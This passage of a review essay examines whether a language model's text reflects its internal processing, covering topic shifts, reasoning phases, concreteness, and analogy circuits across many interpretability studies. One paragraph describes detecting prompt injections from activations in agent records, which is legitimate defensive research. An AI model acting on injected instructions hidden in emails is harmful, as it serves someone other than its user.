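Their timing experiment avoids this problem because the subject changes. They had a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and then ancient Mayan architecture. They copied the activations from each token near the break into a blank run, generated 64 continuations, and measured how similar they were to the original second paragraph. The average similarity across 20 pairs of topics was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

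The figure of 0.65 is the least surprising, because by then the model had already written some of the new paragraph, whereas at the break it had written none. In a companion experiment, the prompt named both topics, asking for a paragraph about cleaning a house and then one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. If the timing prompts did too, the model could have represented the second topic throughout the first paragraph, but the copied activations contained little sign of it until the break.

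This method could miss a plan in the background, because mid-sentence activations mostly lead the model to finish the sentence. To check whether the break itself mattered, Pochinkov and colleagues replaced earlier tokens with a paragraph break. When they did this five tokens before the real break, the similarity to the second topic was 0.45. The model could evidently retrieve the next topic early when it encountered a break, although the researchers concluded that a break has this effect only in certain cases. The same test gave 0.62 at the original break, where the main experiment gave 0.48, so the exact values deserve little weight.

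These results suggest that the two models prepared a topic shift at about the point where a reader sees it, using information already in their context. So a dip in similarity at a paragraph break is fair evidence of when the internal change happened. It isn't evidence of confusion, because the models in these experiments changed the subject on request.

Preparation over longer stretches was harder to detect. Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode an outline of the whole text from the activations at the end of the prompt. The decoded outlines matched the real subject at least moderately well in 54 percent of cases, but only 24 percent shared even minimal detail. Failing to decode a plan doesn't prove that none exists. The models had 3 and 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger models may prepare further ahead. Pochinkov and colleagues cite earlier work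 that traced planning in a model's poems.

### Context that outlasts the subject

A model's activations also contain much information about earlier text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found the weighted sum of the activations at preceding tokens that best matched the activations at the current one. With 500 tokens of context, this sum accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance. Some of this match is automatic, since 500 random directions would account for about 22 percent of a random vector in Gemma 2 2B, where each activation vector has 2,304 numbers.

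Lubana and colleagues then trained a tool that splits the activation vector xₜ at token t into two parts:

xₜ = xₚ,ₜ + xₙ,ₜ

The tool predicts one part of the vector, xₚ,ₜ, from earlier tokens, while the other part, xₙ,ₜ, contains the new information. In web text, the predictable part made up about 80 percent of the reconstructed vector by size, so most of the vector is context from earlier tokens. But it explained only 17 percent of the variance, compared with 66 percent for the new part, so most of the change from token to token is new information.

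They also tested the tool on 50 short stories that GPT-5 had written with clear boundaries between events. The predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike when both tokens came from the same event. The new parts showed little similarity even within an event, and so did the features of ordinary sparse autoencoders, which analyse each token separately. A researcher using only an ordinary sparse autoencoder could therefore miss a topic shift in the activations. The event boundaries were in the text, so the circularity objection applies to the agreement between them and the predictable parts. But the experiment does identify which part of the activations changes at a boundary.

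Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, separated slow from fast information in a different way. They reserved a fifth of an autoencoder's features for high-level content and trained these features to be similar at adjacent tokens of the same text and to differ between texts. The other features, which had no such constraint, mostly captured grammar.

To demonstrate the method, Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts: a biology question about herbicide, an 1832 letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article about *Animal Farm* and a question about abstract algebra. They ran the result through Gemma 2 2B and plotted the eight most active features. Different features switched on and off at the joins, and most stayed fairly steady in between. But some remained active in later texts unrelated to their subject. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that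 the model may have retained the earlier context.

This explanation is plausible because the autoencoder processes one token's activations at a time and has no memory, so whatever kept those features active must have been present in the later activations. But training had selected for features that change slowly, and the demonstration covers eight features in a single spliced text. A feature's label may also be too narrow, in which case the feature could be responding correctly to something in the new text.

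Newer work provides better controls. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) first examined ordinary autoencoders, whose training doesn't reward features that change slowly. After a feature was active, later activations remained aligned with its direction for some time. This alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in documents assembled from unrelated sentences. Part of the persistence must therefore come from the text staying on its subject and repeating the same information.

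Luo and colleagues then built an autoencoder that learns a separate timescale for each feature. At token t, feature j has a state h that mixes its previous state with its new activation a:

hⱼ,ₜ = λⱼ hⱼ,ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ,ₜ

If no new activation arrives, the state halves in about 7 tokens when λ is 0.9 and in about 69 when λ is 0.99. Training sets λ for each feature according to how much the carried-over state helps reconstruct later activations. Most features decayed quickly, but a small group decayed very slowly.

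The researchers tested the slow features on exam questions from different subjects joined together. A probe that used the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as one whose features they selected using the subject labels. This result is more interesting than persistence alone, which the formula guarantees. A state carried over from the previous subject should make the current one harder to identify, so the slow features must also have responded to the change of subject.

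Luo and colleagues also had Gemma 2 2B read records of an AI agent that had encountered a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material such as an email to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. They used only failed attacks, so the agent's later actions did not reveal the injection. Slow features could still be used to detect it up to 350 tokens later, when detection with fast features or ordinary autoencoders had fallen towards chance. Adding the slow features' directions to the activations also made Gemma more likely to answer that an injection had occurred. A change of subject in the text is therefore weak evidence that the earlier subject no longer affects the model, at least when the model is reading a record. The researchers did not test whether the injection affected the original agent.

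A company might track topics to notice when its billing assistant starts to give legal advice. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, trained small classifiers to assign one of seven business topics to every token, using activations from Gemma 3 1B and 4B. They generated 10,000 conversations for training and testing. A quarter of those with several topics changed subject without a connecting phrase like "On a separate note", so a classifier couldn't rely on such phrases. The best classifier scored 97.5 percent on macro-F1, a standard accuracy measure, for text that another model had written.

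The classifiers also worked on Gemma's own responses. With well-chosen features, they assigned 90 to 98 percent of the tokens to a topic the user had requested. Mallagundla and Patel did not test whether the classifiers placed the topic shifts at the right tokens, which would have required hand-labelled responses.

The classifiers transfer because reading a text gives the same activations as writing it. This is convenient for monitoring, but it also means the activations can't show why the writer changed the subject.

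### Phases in reasoning text

Even when a chain of thought stays on one subject, it often moves from setting up the problem to working on it and then to stating an answer. These phases are broader than inflection points, which are single steps. If the phases matched distinct internal states, a reader could follow the model's progress from the text.

In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) looked for such states in three small models. They split each chain of thought into steps at markers in the text, summarised the activations in each step, and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the steps into five groups. After reading the steps in each group, they gave the groups names such as "problem framing" and "answer synthesis". They also calculated how often a step from one group followed a step from another, and found regular patterns.

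The way they summarised the activations makes these patterns hard to interpret. If Xₜ is the table of activations for step t, with a row for each token, they computed

Gₜ = Gₜ₋₁ + XₜᵀXₜ

and described each step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of Gₜ, which measure how much activation has accumulated along its main directions. Adding XₜᵀXₜ can never lower an eigenvalue, so the numbers stay the same or rise with every step. Consider a chain of five identical steps in which each one adds 10 to the largest eigenvalue. The running totals are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and a clustering algorithm asked for five groups would sort the steps by position, although nothing about the reasoning had changed.

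Yu and colleagues treat the average position of each group as support for its name, but the running total itself orders the groups by position. The names came from the text, so they can't be independent evidence that the text matches the activations either. The names also don't fit the order very well. Yu and colleagues describe a typical path from scenario description through option evaluation to answer synthesis, but in their own ranking answer synthesis comes third of the five groups and scenario description fourth. A fairer test would summarise each step separately, compare only steps at similar positions, and have people label the steps without seeing the groups.

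In *How Hard Does It Think?*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same clustering with seven groups but added a measurement that doesn't accumulate over steps. For each step, they measured how similar its tokens' activations were to one another at every layer. They added up how much this pattern of similarities changed between neighbouring layers and called the total "reasoning energy". They interpret high energy as a sign of effort, but a standard model runs every token through the same layers however much the pattern changes.

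The final phase had the highest energy for Gemma 3 4B on questions that combine several facts, and for Llama 3.2 3B on questions that need common sense. It had the lowest energy for Phi-4-mini on school mathematics. These examples differ in both model and task, so it's unclear whether the model or the task causes the difference. A reader can't infer how much internal change is occurring from the fact that a model is summing up its reasoning.

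Chains of thought that led to wrong answers tended to have lower energy in some phases, especially near the end. Wei and colleagues describe this only as a correlation. Their method for predicting wrong answers also uses the number of tokens, so part of its success may come from length, which a stricter test would hold constant.

### Does coherent text come from orderly processing?

A model can write coherent text by following a plan or by choosing each paragraph to fit what it has already written, so coherence alone doesn't show that it planned. The outline experiment by Pochinkov and colleagues fits the second explanation somewhat better, since their decoder found the general subject in advance but few details. A high similarity score may also reflect repetition rather than good writing, as it did with GPT-2.

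A low score also does not mean that the processing is disordered. In the spliced text from Bhalla and colleagues, the similarity between segments would drop sharply at each join, but Gemma's high-level features changed cleanly there and mostly stayed steady in between. Gemma was reading this text, not writing it, so the example shows only that internal changes can be orderly when the subject changes abruptly.

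Writers also differ in coherence for reasons unrelated to how well they think. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* used 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems. The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 to act as a novice student and produce the next remark, then measured the cosine similarity between each remark and what came before. GPT-4.1's remarks scored 0.22 higher than the students' when it was given only the previous remark. When it was also given the problem, the student's earlier inputs and the tutor's feedback, the gap grew to 0.44.

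In the examples, GPT-4.1's remarks were much longer than the students' and often restated the problem. After a student had said only "Two atoms", it said it would lay the problem out step by step and then worked through the whole solution. A long remark that repeats the question will usually resemble the preceding text more than a fragment does. The similarity score therefore partly measures length and repetition, which may explain the extra coherence.

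The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 to estimate the chance that the student would get the next step right. Given only the previous remark, it estimated 69 percent on average, but the students succeeded about 36 percent of the time. With the extra context, its average estimate rose to 83 percent. GPT-4.1 ranked successes above failures only slightly more often than chance, 53 percent of the time with little context and 57 percent with more. The extra context made the text more coherent but the estimates less accurate on average.

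This example usefully shows that coherence can be a poor guide to a model's understanding, but it comes from one set of chemistry problems and a very simple prompt. The researchers measured no activations, so their results don't show whether GPT-4.1's processing was orderly. An open model, WizardLM-2 7B, produced the same pattern of greater coherence and overestimated success. The researchers attribute the coherence mainly to training data in which experts present finished solutions. If they are right, a smooth chain of thought may reflect textbook style more than how the model reached its answer.

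## Abstraction level

A text can stay on one subject while its wording becomes more or less abstract. An explanation full of words like "principle" and "structure" may give the impression that the model reasoned in general terms or thought deeply about the question. But people use the word "abstraction" for three different properties:

- Wording is abstract when it refers to things that people can't perceive directly. "Justice" is abstract in this sense, and "chair" is concrete.
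- A representation is abstract when it captures what many cases have in common. If a model uses the same activations for a reservoir's monthly loss and a bank account's percentage fee, it has a general representation of proportional decline, even if its text mentions only water.
- Researchers often call the later layers of a network more abstract than the earlier ones. In the usual picture, early layers handle grammar, middle layers handle meaning, and late layers combine information from the whole document.

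Wording is a text feature, while generality and depth are internal variables.

### Rating words for concreteness

*Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, 2014) provides the standard measure of abstract wording. More than 4,000 people rated words online from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). They were told that you can explain a concrete word, such as "couch" or "jump", by pointing or demonstrating, but that you need other words to explain an abstract one, such as "justice". The final list has 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions, each rated by about 25 people.

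"Equality" scores 1.41, "atom" 3.34 and "concert" 4.35. Other ratings are harder to defend. "Deafening" also scores 1.41, and "loving" scores lower than "sailing" (1.73 against 4.17), though presumably more people have experienced love. The instructions mentioned all five senses, but the ratings mostly follow sight and touch, and they correlate slightly negatively with how strongly people experience something by hearing it (−0.26). A low score therefore partly means that people can't see or touch what the word refers to.

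The usual score for a passage is the average of its words' ratings:

C(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ c(wᵢ)

*Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) uses this formula, but gives proper nouns missing from the list a 5 and missing function words, such as articles, a 0. Since 0 is below the bottom of the scale, a few extra articles can make a passage look more abstract.

Averages also ignore context. Consider two sentences:

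> Someone broke a window at the concert last month.
>
> The window to book the concert closes this month.

Both sentences contain the nouns "window" (rated above 4.5), "concert" (4.35) and "month" (4.20), so the nouns in each average more than 4.35. In the second sentence "window" means a period of time, but the list gives the word only one rating. Montefinese, Gregori and colleagues (*CONcreTEXT norms*, 2023) collected human ratings of English and Italian words in context, which avoids this problem for the sentences they cover.

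### What a model states and what its activations contain

Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, looked for concreteness inside models from four families. They showed each model a sentence from Wikipedia and asked it to rate how concrete one of the nouns was in that context, from 1 to 5. They recorded the model's written rating and trained a small network to predict the human rating, taken from Brysbaert and colleagues, from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the correlations of the model's written ratings and the network's predictions with the human ratings.

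| Rating | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, with sentence | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| From activations, with sentence | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Stated, word alone | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| From activations, word alone | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Llama's activations seem to contain a better judgment than its written answers (0.88 against 0.66). Part of this gap comes from training, because the small network learned how people use the scale from thousands of human ratings, while the model had to answer without examples. The network probably also learned some peculiarities of the dataset, since the figure of 0.98 is even higher than the correlation between these human ratings and an older set (0.92). Repeated nouns may have helped the network too, because the 25,000 sentences contain only 15,853 different nouns, and prompts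 that leave out the sentence are identical if they are about the same noun.

Every correlation in the table also uses human ratings of words without context as the standard, so a model that correctly treats the booking "window" as abstract scores lower. The fall from 0.98 to 0.88 when the sentence is present could therefore partly reflect understanding, and comparing 0.66 with 0.88 can't show which number comes from better judgments of the word in its sentence. Ratings like those of Montefinese and colleagues would be a fairer standard.

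To study context directly, Ghosh and Jiang had GPT-5.1 write pairs of sentences that used the same concrete noun, once literally and once figuratively, such as a damaged roof and a roof on salaries. They kept 500 pairs that human annotators approved. In all four models, the rating predicted from activations was higher for the literal uses, and the two groups separated in the early layers, starting at layer 2 in Llama. The separation was smaller for verbs, as in grasping a ball and grasping an opportunity.

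Layer 2 is very early for a model to have interpreted a metaphor. Early layers could be separating literal from figurative sentences just by detecting neighbouring words. In the published examples, the literal sentences contain words like "storm" and "shelf", while the figurative ones contain "policy" and "corporate".

### A direction for concreteness

Ghosh and Jiang then tested whether a single direction in the activations could represent concreteness. At each layer they averaged the activations for nouns rated 4 or more, did the same for nouns rated 2 or less, and subtracted:

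w = μ(high) − μ(low)

The vectors from all layers were combined into one direction, and a new sentence's score was how far its activations extended along it. From the middle layers onward, the score separated literal from figurative uses with an AUROC of around 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

The same direction also worked on existing collections of figurative language. For Llama, it scored 0.93 to 0.96 on idioms and metaphors, close to the 0.95 to 0.99 of a classifier trained on the full activations. It scored only 0.60 on one collection of metonymy, where a word stands for something related to it, as when "the church" joins a movement. The lower score makes sense because the people in the church are as concrete as the building.

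Ghosh and Jiang conclude that later layers compress concreteness into one direction, but their results support the slightly weaker claim that one direction is enough for most of the classification. On a second metonymy collection, the full classifier scored 0.96 and the single direction 0.86, so the activations also held useful information outside that direction. The method may also favour later layers. Activations usually grow with depth, so unless the researchers rescaled the vectors, the later ones would have dominated the combined direction.

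They also used the direction for steering. They asked each model to rewrite a sentence "clearly and naturally" and added a multiple of the direction to its activations at one layer. Human judges then classified 100 rewrites in each condition:

| Rewrites out of 100 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal made figurative, steered | 12 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| Literal made figurative, unsteered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
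| Figurative made literal, steered | 71 | 68 | 67 | 75 |
| Figurative made literal, unsteered | 42 | 45 | 52 | 39 |

In one case Llama rewrote a sentence about a woman struggling with a heavy door so that the door "battled her attempts to push it open". This is causal evidence that an internal variable can influence how literal a text is. The effect towards figurative wording is small, though, and stronger steering often added noise. The researchers pushed literal sentences only towards the abstract end and figurative sentences only towards the concrete end, so they did not test whether pushing the other way would have a similar effect. They also acknowledge that the direction may represent other properties correlated with concreteness.

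### Information that models don't use in free writing

Perceptual information can be present in a model without shaping the words it chooses. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four categories: perception and movement, emotions and internal states, social content, and verbal associations. They checked whether models used each category for the same nouns as people did. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at 0.97. Models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states.

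When the researchers instead asked models to rate nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, touch and emotion, the best correlation was 0.76, compared with an estimated human limit of 0.87. The models could evidently judge these properties but did not mention them the way people do.

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to examine the internal activity of two Gemma 3 models. For most dimensions, they found a feature whose activity correlated with the human ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8, sometimes more closely than the model's own stated ratings did. Choosing the best of many features tends to inflate such correlations. When they held a feature at a high value in the smaller model, the model produced more of the matching content, from 1.7 percent more for magnitude to 14.7 percent more for social content.

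In these experiments, a model's choice of words was a poor indicator of what it could represent. So a model whose account of "justice" contains only verbal associations may still have information about the emotions or social situations involved.

### Do later layers hold more abstract information?

In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) trained classifiers on each layer's activations for very short texts. Some were trained to detect a property of a single item, such as whether "an apple" is edible, and others to detect a relation, such as whether the animal in "a leaf and a deer" would eat the food. The hardest task was to tell a valid analogy ("Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken") from one with its last two nouns swapped.

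In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, single items were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7, relations in layers 8 to 12, and analogies in layers 10 to 15. This fits a hierarchy in which later layers combine more information, though the ranges for relations and analogies overlap.

Bogdan also added about 100 words of filler after the short text and read the activations at the end. The classifiers could still detect the original items and relations, but in deeper layers than before, so a deep layer can hold even a narrow fact from earlier in the text. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, relations and analogies each had two peaks, around layers 12 to 16 and again around layers 25 to 33. Bogdan suggests that abstraction may rise and fall with depth, or that large models may run several hierarchies in parallel.

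Other studies also find that depth doesn't match generality closely. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that information about the relation between a word and a more general category, such as "dog" and "animal", was concentrated in the middle layers. The same was true for synonyms and opposites, and the peaks came in no consistent order. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) found that the structure of analogies between stories became easier to read in the middle layers. According to *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), models build abstract features up to a certain depth, and the second half of the layers gradually turns them into a prediction of the next token. The last layers may therefore be closer to particular words than the middle ones are.

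### From abstract wording to deeper or more general processing

Every token passes through the same layers, so "deeper processing" would have to mean that the model needs more layers to predict a word. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tested this by checking which token the model would predict if it stopped at each layer. Function words such as "the" and "of" became the top prediction earlier than nouns, verbs and adjectives. At layer 10, the top prediction was almost twice as likely to match the final token when that token was a function word or punctuation. "Of" is abstract, yet it becomes the top prediction early, probably because grammar makes it easy to predict, so predictability may matter more here than abstraction.

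A model's initial vector for a word, before any layer has processed it, can already reflect how concrete the word is. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, studied these vectors for 40 German nouns and asked people which of three nouns was the odd one out. In BERT, an older language model, and in two simpler word-vector models, distances between the vectors partly matched differences in concreteness. Removing concreteness from the vectors made them agree less with people's choices. GPT-2's initial vectors showed no reliable link with concreteness, so some models may have to compute it in their layers.

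The strongest case for a link between abstract words and broader processing comes from attention. Roy and colleagues measured how widely each token's attention spread over the text, using its entropy:

H(i) = −Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ log Aᵢⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token i gives to token j. Entropy is high when a token attends evenly to many others. Psychologists have argued that people rely more on context to understand abstract words than concrete ones, so Roy and colleagues expected abstract words to have higher entropy in models.

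More concrete words tended to have slightly lower entropy. Averaged over layers, the correlation between concreteness and entropy was −0.12 for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.02 for the 70B version. It was −0.16 and −0.10 for the matching vision-language models, which Meta built by adding image processing to the same text models. Even −0.16 corresponds to less than 3 percent of the variation in entropy. The researchers note that they did not control for word frequency.

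Although the prompts contained no images, the vision-language models also answered more questions correctly than the text models (77.5 against 68.0 percent for the smaller pair), with the largest advantage on the most concrete questions. Their stated concreteness ratings were also closer to people's. Visual training can't easily explain these differences, though Roy and colleagues attribute them to it. Meta said when it released the vision-language models that it had not changed the text models' parameters while adding vision, so without an image the two should behave almost identically. The experiments don't identify another cause. The correlation with attention also differed between the two text models, so a relationship measured in one model may not hold in another.

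Inferring a general representation from abstract wording has even less support. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) found that a word's activations contain both general information about its class, such as its part of speech, and information specific to that word. The analogy about the seed and the egg contains only concrete nouns, but recognizing it requires comparing two relations. Conversely, a model could write "liberty, equality, fraternity" by completing a familiar phrase, without any general reasoning about politics.

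### Connecting wording to computation

Most of these experiments used words that researchers gave to a model. As with the topic classifiers, the results can also apply to a model's own text. But a classifier that finds concreteness in the activations for "window" doesn't show how the model worked out an answer, or why it chose that word. The model did write in the steering experiment, but its task was to rephrase a sentence. Chlapanis and colleagues searched for features at the point where a model was about to write a noun, but another model had written the sentence up to that point.

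A better experiment would measure all three kinds of abstraction while a model solves problems. For example, the model could calculate how much water remains after two months in a reservoir that loses a tenth of its water each month, and how much money remains after two months in an account that loses a fifth of its balance each month. The model would write out its reasoning for many such problems in its own words, and people would rate how concrete those words are in context.

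To test for a general representation, the researcher finds the activations that represent the share left after one month, before the model has written that share down. The researcher copies them from the bank problem into the reservoir problem. If the model represents proportional decline in a general way, its answer should change from 81 percent (0.9²) to 64 percent (0.8²). If it handles water and money separately, the copied activations should have no such effect.

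To measure depth, a researcher could use the settling layer from *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), the earliest layer from which the top prediction stays the same through the last layer. Most tokens settle late in most models, so any differences in settling layer may be small. The researcher would also have to compare tokens of similar predictability, frequency and position.

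If the copied activations change the answer equally often whether the model's wording is concrete or abstract, the wording is almost no evidence of whether the processing is general (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The researcher could then steer the model along the concreteness direction while it reasons. If this changes the wording but not the layers at which the answer settles or the effect of copying, abstract wording in that model is a matter of style.

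## Links between different domains

The invented passage compares a reservoir to a savings account. Mentioning both subjects takes only two words, so the comparison does not show that the model combined what it had learned about water with what it had learned about banking.

A model integrates two domains internally if its processing of one depends on its information about the other. Researchers can test this with activation patching. For example, a model might mention a bank's fee in its account of water. If changing the model's representation of the fee leaves that account unchanged, the model didn't use the information about banking to produce it.

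### Three processes behind one analogy

Psychologists usually divide analogy-making into several processes. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) illustrates them by comparing the solar system with an atom. Retrieval means finding a suitable comparison in memory. Mapping means working out which parts play the same role, such as the sun and the nucleus. A planet and an electron also correspond because each orbits something else, though they are very different objects. Someone who has mapped these parts can extend the comparison, for example from gravity to electromagnetism.

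Suppose a model writes that an electron goes around the nucleus as a planet goes around the sun. At least three processes could produce this sentence:

- The model recalls a stock comparison. Its training text contained this one many times, so it can complete the sentence as it would complete a proverb.
- The model maps the relation while writing. Its activations represent the relation between planet and sun, and it applies that relation to the atom.
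- The model links the two halves afterwards. It mentions planets for some unrelated reason, perhaps a chance draw during sampling, and works out what they share with electrons only when both are on the page.

If the model maps the relation between the two domains while writing a comparison, a researcher should be able to read that relation from its activations before it writes the second half, and changing those activations should change what it writes. If it links the halves afterwards, the relation should be readable only once both are in the text. If it depends on stock comparisons, it should do much worse on new ones. A model can also combine these processes, for instance by recalling the atom comparison and then mapping new details onto it.

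Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, studied what mapping could look like inside a model. They trained very small models on two sets of items that had no members in common but the same pattern of relations. The models saw most of the matching pairs, each joined by a special token f, and had to work out the missing ones. The researchers measured how far apart the matching items' vectors were:

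E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the vector for item i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if items i and j match and 0 otherwise. The models began to find the missing partners only after E had fallen substantially during training. They did this roughly by addition, since an item's vector plus the vector for f was close to its partner's vector. The ability never appeared with only 100 kinds of relation, perhaps because the items' roles were too hard to tell apart.

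The researchers also gave Gemma 2 2B and 9B a similar puzzle in a prompt. E fell in the later layers as the probability of the correct answer rose. Most of this evidence is correlational, as Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge. The main puzzles had two perfectly matching sets and an explicit signal to look for a partner, which analogies in ordinary prose rarely have. A fall in E may therefore indicate mapping, but it can't yet be used to test for it.

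### Links that the text leaves out

A model can also combine facts without mentioning the connection. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". They traced how it did this by replacing parts of the model with 30 million more interpretable features and calculating which features influenced which. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. A shortcut that bypassed the Texas features also contributed.

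They then tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model continue with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

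The Dallas and Austin example shows a model combining two facts, although both belong to the same subject rather than to distant domains. The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A text that doesn't link two facts is therefore very weak evidence that the model didn't connect them.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published successful cases, so their example proves that hidden steps can occur, but not how often. Later work found more hidden steps. In 2026 Anthropic described the J-space, a set of internal representations that it found by looking for concepts the model could put into words. When Claude received a multi-step mathematics problem, the intermediate steps appeared in the J-space in the right order. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested models that process images with questions such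 as which administrative division contains the capital of the country whose flag is in the picture. Replacing only the internal representation of the country could change the final answer.

When a model answers a multi-step question, the intermediate facts do not always become readable in its activations before the final answer does. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four steps. They copied activations from each layer into a second prompt that led the model to describe what those activations represented. In two-step questions, the intermediate fact became readable in earlier layers than the answer. In four-step questions, on average, Llama's final answer became readable at the end of the question by layer 4.2, while the first intermediate fact became readable at the question's starting subject only by layer 5.6.

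The researchers suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later layers select among them. Readings from early layers are noisy, but this order remained after the researchers filtered out doubtful readings. Even so, an answer that is readable in an early layer is not necessarily final.

The same study shows that a model can know two facts without being able to combine them. Llama answered 1,214 of the questions correctly, but failed another 1,294 even though it answered each step correctly when asked about it separately. So a text that displays detailed knowledge of two domains doesn't show that the model can use them together.

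### Tracing analogies inside models

*The Curious Case of Analogies* looks for mapping more directly, by having models complete analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. It first checks that each model knows the facts involved, then removes every analogy that the model can complete without the first pair, because "1984" alone may be enough to suggest Orwell. These filters exclude many cases of simple recall.

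The researchers blocked the final token's attention to different parts of the analogy to find where the important information was. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers mattered more. They then decoded the activations at these two positions and found facts about the author and the book whether or not the model answered correctly. They found the relation "author of" much more often when the model answered correctly.

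The researchers also tried to repair wrong answers in two stages. They first replaced the opening pair with one that had the same relation, taken from an analogy the model had completed correctly. If the model still failed, they copied the activations at the second item, such as "Jane Austen", onto the word "as", which links the two pairs.

| Share of errors fixed | Gemma 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 2 13B |
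|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| By patching, among the remaining errors | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| By both stages together | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

The patching results are causal evidence that information from one pair can affect the answer about another. They also suggest that these models often fail to apply a relation even when the first pair is a good one, whereas people usually find this fairly easy. But the percentages are probably too high, because they come from whichever combination of layers worked best, and the repairs covered only three relations. The activations at "Jane Austen" also encode that she was a writer, so copying them could have made any writer's name more likely without the model transferring the relation.

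In a second experiment, models chose which of two stories was analogous to a source story. The wrong option shared more of its nouns with the source. The researchers counted a token from one story and a token from the other as a match if each was the other's most similar token, judging by their activations:

M = (number of mutual matches) / (number of tokens in the shorter story)

In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". M, the score for alignment between the stories, was higher for the true analogy than for the wrong option when a model chose correctly, especially in the middle layers, and lower in most layers when it chose incorrectly. The researchers did not alter the alignment to see whether the choice changed, so the alignment could be a by-product of recognizing the analogy.

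Models may also contain information about a parallel that they don't report when asked. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) compared probes with direct questions on two tasks. The narrative task was to find stories that illustrated the same proverb as a given story. The rhetorical task was to find phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons that mirrored the form or meaning of a given phrase. The scores below are mean average precision, which is 1 if every true match ranks above every other candidate.

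| Method | Narrative parallels | Rhetorical parallels |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama's activations | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Llama 1B, asked directly | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, asked directly | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Distance within the text alone | not tested | 0.98 |

McGovern and colleagues interpret the gap between 0.93 and 0.18 as knowledge that Llama has but can't use when asked. The last row suggests that position could explain the gap instead. Parallel phrases usually stand close together, so a program that uses only the distance between them beats every other method. The probes used activations computed from whole sermons, which can reveal position. When the researchers questioned the models directly, they shuffled the candidates to remove this clue. The probe may therefore have succeeded mostly because it had positional information that the questions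 lacked.

Narrative parallels are closer to links between domains, because two stories can illustrate the same proverb in unrelated settings. For these parallels, the probe found little that Llama's answers didn't already show. Llama 1B's answers ranked a true match above a false one 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better, but their activations aren't public, so outsiders can't run the same comparison on them.

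### Semantic distance and creativity

Researchers often measure how remote an association is by its semantic distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity of the two words' vectors. The Divergent Association Task, a creativity test designed for people, asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. The score for n words is their average distance multiplied by 100:

S = 100 × [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σᵢ<ⱼ (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ))

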